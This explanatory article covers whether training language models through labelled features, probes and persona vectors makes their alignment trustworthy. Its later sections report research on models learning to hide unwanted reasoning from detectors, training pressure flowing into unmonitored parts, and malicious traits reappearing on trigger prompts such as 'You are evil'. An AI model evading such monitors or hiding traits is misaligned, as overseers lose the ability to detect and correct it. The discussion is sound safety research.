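# Does training with interpretable components make a model's alignment more trustworthy?

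## What it means to build training out of human-labelled features

Training with interpretable components is a family of methods for shaping the behaviour of a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by scoring whole answers and adjusting the network until better-scoring answers become more common. Methods in this family also use patterns in the network's internal numbers that people have named, such as "deception" or "formal tone". Advocates argue that this lets developers see what a model is learning and steer the learning. Critics suspect that the names mostly make for a persuasive story. The dispute concerns both alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them.

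### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, each list has 1,024 numbers. We can treat the list as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, which lets us talk about directions in that space.

Individual neurons are usually hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look at directions that span many neurons. A feature is a direction in the activations that people treat as one unit of meaning. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activations onto its direction (multiplying the two entry by entry, then adding up the results). They can change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction, which is called steering,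 or by removing its contribution, which is called ablation.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of it. In the strong form, all concepts are best represented this way, and activations are roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. In the weak form, only some concepts are best represented this way. They call linearity a useful approximation. The weak form has decent support, since steering along single directions often changes behaviour as expected, but the strong form has well-documented counterexamples. A companion hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to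 each other.

Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict a concept and causally affect its expression; it isn't enough that people treat the feature as a unit. They also caution that finding a direction that turns refusals on and off does not show that the model represents refusal only there. Training that acts on that direction alone may leave any other representations of refusal unchanged.

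### The sparse autoencoder

If a model holds more features than dimensions, somebody has to work out which directions they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave a version that fits on three lines:

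- Encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the activation vector, and each row of the matrix M is one feature direction, scaled to length 1. The encoder projects x onto every feature direction, adds an offset b, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result is the sparse code c, which lists how strongly each feature is present. The decoder multiplies each feature direction by its entry in c and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training lowers the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries in c.

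A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the offsets be −4, −4 and 0, and let α be 0.1. For the activation (3, 4), the projections are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the offsets gives −1, 0 and 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The code (3, 4, 0) also gives a perfect reconstruction, but its penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the code that uses one feature over the one that uses two.

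Reconstruction is rarely this accurate. The same autoencoder encodes the activation (3, 5) as (0, 1, 5.8), which decodes to (3.48, 5.64), a squared error of 0.64. In large models the error can be substantial. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

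The loss also has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will be meaningful, and they often are, but not always. For example, a feature for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant feature already covers that word and activating both would increase the loss.

### How features get their labels

The autoencoder produces features that have numbers but no names. A feature fires when its entry in the code is above zero. To name a feature, someone collects the texts on which it fires most strongly, looks for what they have in common, and writes a short description, called the label. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but another language model does it when there are millions. This approach goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations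 for every neuron in the older GPT-2.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure for autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran their models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and asked it for an interpretation. Interpreting a million features cost about $200. The choice of excerpts affects the label. Showing the model only the strongest cases tends to produce a specific label that misses the weaker ones, while showing it cases from the whole range sometimes produces a label too broad to be useful.

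Researchers then score the label by testing how well a language model can use it to predict when the feature fires. In simulation scoring, the model estimates how strongly the feature fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In detection scoring, it only picks out which excerpts make the feature fire, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens have been highlighted. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five labels from one of their dictionaries. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a negative correlation. The best score of the five, 0.57, went to a label that covers two unrelated things, the number 5 and (more weakly) personal names. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature fires, not necessarily that the feature has a single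 meaning.

The scores are also less stable than they appear. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one small model, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

These scores all concern what makes a feature fire, but a developer who trains with a feature needs to know how it affects the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which steers the model with the feature and measures how much easier it becomes for a scorer to guess the label from the text the model writes. A developer may learn little from a label that scores well on detection about the effect of steering with the feature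 or training on it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property that people have chosen in advance, such as whether a claim is false. An autoencoder's directions, by contrast, are named only after they are found. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey, describes the usual workflow for building probes. Researchers collect labelled examples, run them through the frozen model while recording activations at various layers, then fit the same kind of classifier at each layer to see where the property is easiest to detect. A linear probe computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation vector, σ converts the result into a probability, and the weights w are a direction in activation space. A simpler method subtracts the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts that show the property, and uses the difference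 as the direction.

With a probe, researchers don't have to guess what to call a feature, but the probe picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the false claims in the training set happen to be longer, the probe may learn to detect length instead. Even a probe that tracks falsehood well shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

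### Where a named component can enter training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into something like an assistant. In preference training, each example is a prompt with two answers, one that a person or another model preferred and one that they rejected, and training adjusts the model's weights to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

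Either way, a great many wishes end up in a single comparison or number. If preferred answers happen to contain more bullet points as well as better reasoning, nothing in the signal indicates which difference was the point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trace flattery and over-formatted answers to this kind of ambiguity. They propose to reduce it with interpretable components, meaning labelled features, probes or named concepts that do some of the work of training. (One of them, Thomas McGrath, works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.)

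Developers can first use features when choosing the training data. Bhalla and colleagues ran an autoencoder over both answers in each pair of a public preference dataset and ranked the groups of features that fire more on one side than the other. A developer can use the ranking to decide which differences should not count, then drop or down-weight the examples or individual tokens that carry them. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction to the prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction is meant to account for the trait, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to change. The developer then leaves the instruction out when the model is deployed.

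Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a probe's output or a feature's activation from the reward. If the probe or feature detects flattery, for example, an answer no longer gains reward merely by being flattering.

Developers can also edit a model's activations during training. One counterintuitive method steers the model towards flattery during training to stop it from learning flattery. The steering already makes flattering answers likely, so the weights do not have to change to produce them, and the flattery should disappear when the steering stops. Other methods instead ablate the unwanted direction during training.

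A more restrictive approach lets training act only through named features. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter that outputs only how much to raise or lower autoencoder features at one layer. Every change the training makes therefore corresponds to specific features in the autoencoder's dictionary. On the larger model, the adapter adjusts an average of 58 features per token.

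Finally, developers can build named concepts into the network itself. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report on Steerling-8B, a language model their own organisation, Guide Labs, developed along these lines with more than 33,000 concepts. No list of concepts covers everything, so an unnamed part of the model contributes the rest of each prediction.

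In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that falls outside this family because it doesn't change the model's weights. It uses preference data to choose which autoencoder features to edit while the model generates text. These edits are easy to log, but they warn that a logged edit may not have a reliable human-readable meaning. The same is true of edits made in training.

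It matters a good deal whether the interpretable component remains in the model after training. Data selection, reward shaping and temporary steering leave an ordinary network with different weights. The labels describe how training pushed the network, but finding out how the network responded takes separate work. Ferrao's adapter and the concept bottleneck stay in the model, so people can inspect the named parts whenever it runs, although those parts can still drift away from their labels.

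### Three questions, and two senses of trust

If one of these methods seems to work, that could mean that the trained model behaves better, that we can use the method to explain why the model behaves well, or that we now have grounds for relying on the model in untested situations. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one can be quite weak evidence for another.

With Ferrao and colleagues' adapter, the 9-billion-parameter model's preference loss fell from 6.09 to 2.46, below the 2.74 of a conventionally trained version. Its score on a truthfulness benchmark rose slightly, but its accuracy on school-level maths word problems fell from 76% to zero. This is an off-target effect, a change in a behaviour that the intervention was not aimed at. Conventional training did similar damage to the smaller model, so the problem is not unique to the adapter, which Ferrao and colleagues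 offer as a diagnostic tool rather than a product. They suspect that the features useful for fitting the preference data are entangled with those needed for arithmetic, but this is a conjecture made after the fact, because the list of edits by feature did not by itself explain the collapse.

Developers can also improve a model's behaviour while misunderstanding why it improved. For example, a feature labelled "flattery" might actually fire on exclamation marks. If flattering answers tend to contain exclamation marks, penalising the feature might well reduce flattery, and the developer would wrongly assume that the feature represented it. The mistake would become apparent only with a model that flattered without exclamation marks. Even a correct explanation of why a model behaves well on familiar prompts may not predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, where other parts of the network affect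 the output.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is sensible for a research field, but it is awkward here because it counts success at changing behaviour as understanding even when nobody can predict what the model will do next, which is what we need to know in untested situations.

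Trust is an attitude people have towards a model, whereas a model is trustworthy if it will in fact behave acceptably on a given kind of task and under given conditions. People can trust a model that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. Labels in plain English affect trust directly because people can read them. They make a model more trustworthy only if training on them improved the model, or if they help someone notice when it did not. Sharkey and colleagues list greater trust as a benefit of understanding AI systems because it would allow their use in safety-critical settings, but greater trust is a benefit only where it is deserved.

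If an account would satisfy its audience whether or not it was true of the model, it is a convincing story rather than an explanation. The audience cannot tell the two apart by how satisfied they feel, so they need a test of the model that played no part in training it. A probe that served as the reward in training cannot be that test for the resulting model.

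## The case that labelled features show what a model is learning

The fullest argument that labels can give developers more than a convincing story is *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Goodfire. McGrath calls the approach "intentional design". Goodfire has a financial interest in it. That month the company announced, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offers "the first platform for intentional model design". Much of the supporting theory, in the paper by Bhalla and colleagues, also comes from Goodfire. The company has some standing outside its own customers, since OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Goodfire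 would be one of four outside organisations to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards on site.

### The argument

In the essay, McGrath calls the way developers train models now "guess and check". They choose data and an objective, train, test the result, adjust something and train again, and hope that their tests cover everything they care about. Control engineers would call this an open loop, because nobody measures where training is heading until it ends. A thermostat closes the loop by reading the temperature and adjusting the heating to match. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath said that closing the loop in training requires both observation and control, and that interpretability can supply the observation.

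Developers need to observe training because models learn more from data than anyone intends. Any body of text contains word frequencies, hints about which strings to memorise, and ideas that happen to occur together, and a network learns these along with the intended lesson. Outside Goodfire, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore also report that models acquire biases from seemingly harmless training data with no explicit cues.

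Preference data have this problem too. The non-profit institute Ai2 reports in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026) that training its Olmo model on its public preference dataset, Dolci, made the model more capable overall, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. In some of the examples, the preferred answer complied with such a request and the rejected one didn't. Training also made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Developers would probably have thought to test for compliance with harmful requests, but hardly for this kind of fan fiction.

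If each part of a training update came with a label, developers could see these lessons and choose among them. McGrath writes that learning is now "all-or-nothing", because a developer can only take everything an example teaches or drop the example. With labels, developers could use feedback such as "stop talking like a pirate" to choose which parts of the update to discard. Such feedback would also carry much more information than a single score for the whole answer. No person could read every update, so McGrath imagines a language model doing it, guided by a written set of principles. The case for watching the lessons is even stronger in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training material and nobody can read it in advance.

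McGrath argues that intentional design doesn't hard-wire anything into the network, because the network still finds its own solutions and the developer only filters what it learns. The distinction matters because building human ideas into networks has a poor record in AI, where general methods that use more computing power have tended to win. The developer can filter loosely or tightly, depending on how well they understand the task, so there are many options between accepting any program that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand.

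According to this argument, developers who saw and chose what a model learned know why it behaves as it does. How much they know depends on the methods they used to observe and select what it learned.

### How a training update breaks into features

Training computes a gradient, which gives, for each number in the network, how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The same calculation gives a gradient for the activations at every token. Let g_t be the negative of that gradient at token t, so that it points in the direction in which shifting the activations would lower the loss fastest. A footnote to McGrath's essay gives a score for each feature on a text of T tokens:

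- score_i = (1/T) × Σ_t c_i,t (f_i · g_t)

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, and c_i,t is how strongly that feature fires at token t. The product f_i · g_t is large when f_i lines up with the direction in which training pushes. A positive score means that training on the text would tend to strengthen the feature.

Because the score is weighted by c_i,t, it also estimates how much ablating a feature would raise the loss. An autoencoder represents the activations as a sum of terms c_i,t f_i, so ablating feature i shifts the activations by −c_i,t f_i. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by c_i,t (f_i · g_t). A feature therefore scores highly if it is present in the text and the model would predict the text worse without it.

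In a simple example, a text has two tokens and the activations have two dimensions. A pirate feature lies along (1, 0) and an arithmetic feature along (0, 1). At the first token, "Arr", the pirate feature fires at 4, the arithmetic feature is at 0, and g is (0.5, 0.1). At the second, "12", they fire at 1 and 3, and g is (0.2, 0.4). The pirate feature scores (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 2 = 1.1, and the arithmetic feature scores (0 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. Training on this text would strengthen both features, the pirate feature more than the arithmetic one.

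McGrath's example is a real text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The decomposition shows the features for both rising, along with unexpected ones such as "transitional phrases beginning with So" and "encouraging and positive language". McGrath concedes that a developer could solve this toy problem in other ways, such as by writing the same solutions without the accent. But the decomposition works on each example as it arrives and needs no extra data.

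The essay calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky", and the formula shows some of the reasons. If a feature is inactive throughout a text, every c_i,t is zero and so is its score, even if training might be about to activate it strongly. The score also describes activations, but training changes weights, and each weight change alters the activations on many other texts.

Developers can also look for lessons across a whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues compare the features that fire on preferred and rejected answers, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) presents the method as a way to predict, before training starts, what it will amplify or suppress. Wang and colleagues address the same question without labelling any features. They average a model's activations over the candidate data, add the average to the untrained model's activations while it runs, and see which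 biases appear. So developers can sometimes foresee an unintended lesson without a label, although a label may help them find the part of the data or the network to change.

### Preference training as a tilt of the starting model

To choose among lessons, a developer needs some account of how several lessons combine in one reward. Bhalla and colleagues take theirs from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write π₀(y|x) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

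- average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the drift counts. The best possible model is

- π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. To see why, substitute this definition into the first expression. After rearranging, the quantity for any model π equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no model does better than π*.

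The result is an exponential tilt of the starting model. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales. Bhalla and colleagues next suppose that the reward bundles together separate judgements, one for each concept. If c_i(x, y) is the score that a classifier for concept i gives an answer, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

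- log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ_i log c_i(x, y) + K(x)

where K(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Each concept now has its own term. If one term stands for something the developer never meant to reward, subtracting it gives the model that training would have produced without it.

Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt with a probability of 50% each, and β is 0.5. The first answer gets a reward of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for bold type, and the second gets nothing. Training on the first answer's total reward of 1 multiplies its odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 88%. If the developer subtracts the bold-type term, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3, and the probability rises to only about 77%, so the bold type accounts for the other 11 percentage points.

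Subtracting one concept leaves the others intact only if the concepts are statistically independent, as Bhalla and colleagues assume. If we treat each c_i as the probability that an answer has some property, their product is the probability that it has all the properties only when they are independent. An answer with a 50% chance of seeming helpful and a 50% chance of seeming well laid out has a 25% chance of seeming both if readers judge the two separately, but a 50% chance if they judge helpfulness by the layout. The same problem affects the subtraction. Suppose helpful answers in the classifier's training examples tended to use more bold type, so that the classifier outputs 0.7 for bold type instead of 0.4. Subtracting 0.7 leaves a reward of 0.3 and a probability of about 65%. The developer believes that this removed only the reward for bold type, but it also removed half of the reward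 for helpfulness.

Bhalla and colleagues blame this assumption for their main failures. For example, when they targeted one formatting habit, several others changed too. They suggest that future methods should model how concepts nest, since bold type is part of formatting, which is part of style.

A more general limit is that the formula describes where ideal training would end up if each answer's probability could move separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt and is trained with rewards for only some of them. We can use the formula to work out how lessons add up on a prompt whose reward we know, but not to predict what reward the network will in effect apply to an unfamiliar prompt.

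### Four ways to explain a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues describe four existing methods as ways to "explain away" an unwanted concept. The phrase comes from probability theory. Wet grass is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Similarly, if something else already accounts for the bold type in preferred answers, training is less likely to make the model favour bold type.

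**Reward shaping** subtracts the feature or probe's reading, s, directly from the reward, r, so the new reward is r − λs. With λ at 1 and an accurate reading of 0.4, this gives the 77% in the example. A λ above 1 subtracts more than the data added, and a negative λ amplifies the concept.

**Inoculation prompting** changes the starting point but not the reward. Suppose an instruction to use bold type raises the first answer's starting probability from 50% to 69%, which multiplies its odds by 2.2. To reach the 88% implied by the preference data, training then only has to multiply the odds by another 3.3. When the developer removes the instruction, the starting odds return to even, and multiplying them by 3.3 gives 77%, the same result as before. This assumes that what the model learned with the instruction carries over unchanged without it.

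The strength of the instruction matters. If the instruction raised the answer's starting probability to 95%, training would have to lower it to 88%, and without the instruction the model would choose that answer only about 28% of the time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, saw cases of this, which they call overinoculation. The method worked when they rewarded answers that were both playful and brief but asked for brevity in the training prompts. The resulting model was almost as playful as one trained without the request, and had picked up almost none of the brevity.

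Activation steering, like inoculation, makes bold answers more likely only during training, but it does so by adding a direction to the model's activations instead of words to the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues draw on an account in which a prompt supplies evidence for a concept, while steering shifts the network's prior probability for the concept. Both add to the same log-odds, so if this account is right, the two methods should be largely interchangeable, at least while their effects are small.

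With **data filtering**, the developer drops the examples in which bold type accounts for the preference, so they no longer need explaining. Bold type then stops predicting which answer wins, and its term drops out of the reward. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses a probe to find the preference data that taught a model to comply with certain harmful requests. Retraining without those examples significantly reduces the behaviour. Filtering can keep a model from learning a behaviour but can't train it in the opposite direction, and it works best when the concept is confined to a few identifiable parts of the data.

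All four change what the training signal pushes the model to learn. McGrath contrasts this with deleting the pirate-accent direction from each gradient, which fails because the network learns the accent through other parts. Not all four are closed-loop, however. In the interview, McGrath points out that a standard inoculation prompt is still open-loop control, because developers attach the same instruction to every example, whether or not the example contains the unwanted lesson.

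### Preventative steering with persona vectors

Researchers have studied one version of steering closely enough to test whether "explaining away" is the right account of it. It uses persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery or malice. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. (McGrath is also a co-author of the 2026 paper, and Goodfire helped to fund it.)

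The researchers prompt a language model to answer a set of questions with the trait and again without it, and have another model discard answers that don't follow the prompt. They then run both sets of answers through the model they intend to train. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations on the two sets. During training, they add εv to the activations at one layer for every token, where ε sets the strength. They stop adding it after training.

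Grant and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers written to be malicious, then had a language model grade its new answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Ordinary training gave a score of 91.7, and training with the persona vector at a strength of 2 gave 33.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for flattery left 95%. This is good evidence that the protection depends on what the vector represents, and doesn't come from disturbing the activations in just any way.

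The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. If the vector explains the malice away, the model should predict malicious text better while the vector is present. Inoculation prompts had this effect, lowering the average loss from 3.70 to 3.36. The persona vector raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. At low strengths the persona vector lowered the loss, but its protection kept improving well past the strength at which the loss began to rise.

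Grant and colleagues propose that, at these strengths, the vector adds more malice than fitting the data requires, so training pushes back against it. The gradients are consistent with this, since they pushed the activations towards the "evil" direction without the vector and away from it with the vector. Yet when the researchers removed that part of the gradient, the vector still gave some protection, so the push can't be the whole mechanism either. They conclude that a complete account remains open, so developers can evidently use a named direction successfully before they know how it works.

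The vector also interfered with learning a harmless habit from the same data. Grant and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with malicious answers written entirely in capitals. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals, while training with the vector produced only 50.8%. Stronger steering stopped nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering for side effects on safety, which earlier checks of the method had not measured. They trained three open models on data that taught either flattery or hallucination (making up facts), at steering strengths from 0 to 3. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but refusal rates did. On a Qwen model, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, though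 the model still scored 77.3% for hallucination.

That side effect was welcome, and part of it may have been the return of refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. The flattery vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On a Llama model, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while another benchmark showed a slight improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector's biggest effect can be on something other than the trait it is named after.

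### From choosing the lessons to knowing why the model is safe

The last step of the advocates' argument is that developers who choose what a model is taught also know why it is safe. In its funding announcement, Goodfire says that interpretability promises to show what models do and why, and how they will behave in contexts that developers can't otherwise replicate.

Two models could refuse every harmful request in a test for different reasons. Training might have strengthened features for recognising harm in one model, and features for a few stock phrases that happened to appear in the harmful requests in the other. An accurate record of what each model learned would let us distinguish them and predict that the second will fail when somebody rephrases the request. McGrath adds that intentional design gives interpretability a measurable goal, which is for its tools to make training produce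 the desired results. Using labels to choose what a model learns would probably not keep working if the labels carried no information.

McGrath claims less than this for present methods and says they can shape "relatively simple behaviors". McGrath also calls for extensive testing before anyone uses them in frontier training, and suggests keeping some interpretability tools out of training as an independent check. Concluding that we know why a model is safe also requires several premises that the methods don't establish by themselves.

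Labels must correctly describe what features do when training strengthens or weakens them. Some methods, such as concept ablation fine-tuning, depend heavily on this. It ablates unwanted directions during training, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points out that a person or another model must first choose those directions by reading the texts that activate each candidate most strongly. If they misread a direction, the developer may stop the model from learning something it should learn. Persona vectors don't require this step, because people choose the trait in advance, but like probes they pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of answers used to compute them. Labels must also stay accurate as training changes the network, which McGrath ranks among the hardest open problems.

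The list of lessons must include the ones that matter, but it can miss a lesson that works through a feature that is inactive on the training text, or through the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A lesson can also be spread over many features. In the interview, McGrath gives the example of the days of the week, which models tend to represent as points around a loop. An autoencoder may split this loop into seven unrelated features, so that adjusting the Monday feature does nothing about Tuesday.

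Choosing what a model learns also requires that rejecting one lesson leaves the others intact, which is the independence assumption again, and that the rejected lesson stays out of the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, give a reason to doubt the second condition. They trained models on insecure code, which can make a model broadly malicious, and inoculated them with an instruction that described the assistant as evil. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The models had still learned the trait, though the inoculation had changed when they expressed it.

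Even if all of this holds, the formula for the tilt still includes the starting model π₀. An account of the lessons explains only how the trained model differs from the starting model, and the trained model may keep doing whatever the starting model did. Bhalla and colleagues' model, for example, flattered users a good deal before preference training began, and shaping the reward more strongly only returned flattery to roughly that level. To know why a trained model is safe, developers would also need to know what was in the model before preference training.

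## The case that labelled features give only a convincing story

Sceptics can accept that training with labelled features changes a model's behaviour but deny that it shows why the model is safe. This worry predates the methods. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished models whose workings people can follow from models that are only explained after the fact. He warned that developers who tune after-the-fact explanations to satisfy an audience may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", even unintentionally. A feature's label could mislead in the same way, since it is also added after the fact.

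### Many labels fit the same examples

Suppose all 40 excerpts used to label a feature show somebody admitting a mistake. "Honesty" fits them, but so do "apology" and "first-person sentences about the past". These labels differ only in how they apply to texts outside the sample, such as an insincere apology or a blunt refusal to lie. A developer who chooses "honesty" and trains the model to activate the feature more strongly may get a model that apologises more without being more honest.

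More excerpts would rule out some of the candidates, but the features themselves are also partly arbitrary. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, points out that even if an autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly at a given level of sparsity, a different set of features could do equally well. (Potts, a Stanford researcher, helped to develop a rival method, and wrote these remarks as notes to a comic song that mocks both methods.) For example, one autoencoder might represent an apology with a single feature that fires at 6. Another might have two features along the same direction, with offsets of −2 and −4, which fire at 4 and 2. Both give the same reconstruction and, with α at 0.1, the same penalty of 0.6, so the loss doesn't favour either account of the model. Yet the second autoencoder has a feature that fires only on strong apologies, which someone might well label "grovelling".

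Potts adds that increasing sparsity makes features look more interpretable but makes the autoencoder less faithful to the model. Any mathematical guarantees the autoencoder has also don't cover the labels, which are text generated by a language model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same concern about newer tools that describe activations directly in sentences. A tool might describe a model as "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activation encodes no such reasoning.

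Advocates can reply that a label is a hypothesis that people can test. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath also argues that broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution are fairly easy to detect and shape with current tools, unlike finer mechanisms. This reply is good for verbosity, since anyone can count the words in an answer and notice if the label was wrong, but it's weaker for honesty. "Honest" and "sounds honest" agree on nearly every answer a developer can check, and differ mainly on those the developer can't. The objection to labels therefore gives developers a reason to test them on new cases before relying on them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

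### What training can learn outside the labelled features

Even if every label were correct, the labelled features would not make up the whole model. This is the main objection from Goodfire's critics on the AI safety forum LessWrong. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (Benson, 2026) describes a familiar failure, in which developers penalise "bad thoughts" that a detector finds and the model learns to have them where the detector misses them. Goodfire's approach differs in that it splits up the gradient and chooses among the parts, but Benson was unsure whether the difference mattered. A commenter replied that it would matter only if developers "could correctly interpret all the semantic components". They can't, the commenter argued, so "the selection pressure just goes into the parts that you don't know about".

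For example, suppose each training step changes the network by 100 units, and labelled features account for 80 of them. One of these features, labelled "flattery", accounts for 5. The remaining 20 units have no label, and 1 of them also makes the model flatter people, though nobody knows it. If the developer blocked the flattery feature, the labels would show no change towards flattery, but 95 units would still go through, including the unlabelled one that increases flattery.

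The block has cut the push towards flattery from 6 units per step to 1. But suppose the preferred answers are so flattering that the model needs 60 units to match them. Ordinary training would get there in 10 steps and training with the block in 60, which is still a tiny fraction of a real training run. It could well take fewer than 60, because training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and more of the unlabelled 20 units could come to carry flattery. The developer would end up with a flattering model and a training record that shows no rise in flattery.

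The estimated size of the unlabelled part depends on how it is measured. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that running a model on an autoencoder's reconstructions becomes a more misleading test as models grow. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 might visibly change its output, but a much larger model might still predict most common words with the 5% that survive. This is a thought experiment, but it gives a reason not to assume that accounting for 80% of a model's predictions means accounting for 80% of its mechanism.

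Potts also argues that a dictionary of fixed size can't be expected to cover an unlimited number of possible concepts. When no feature for a concept appears, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it. They can only change the setup and train another autoencoder. Potts estimates that repeating Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders, would cost at least $210,000 in training compute alone. Eric Ho concedes in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit".

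A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) proposed avoiding the problem by running only the part of the model that people understand. Neel Nanda, who wrote the post and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that autoencoder reconstructions could still "smuggle in lots of things". For example, a feature might fire at 3.2 on one text and 3.7 on another, and the rest of the network could use that difference for something the label doesn't mention. The model could therefore also learn something unlabelled within a labelled feature.

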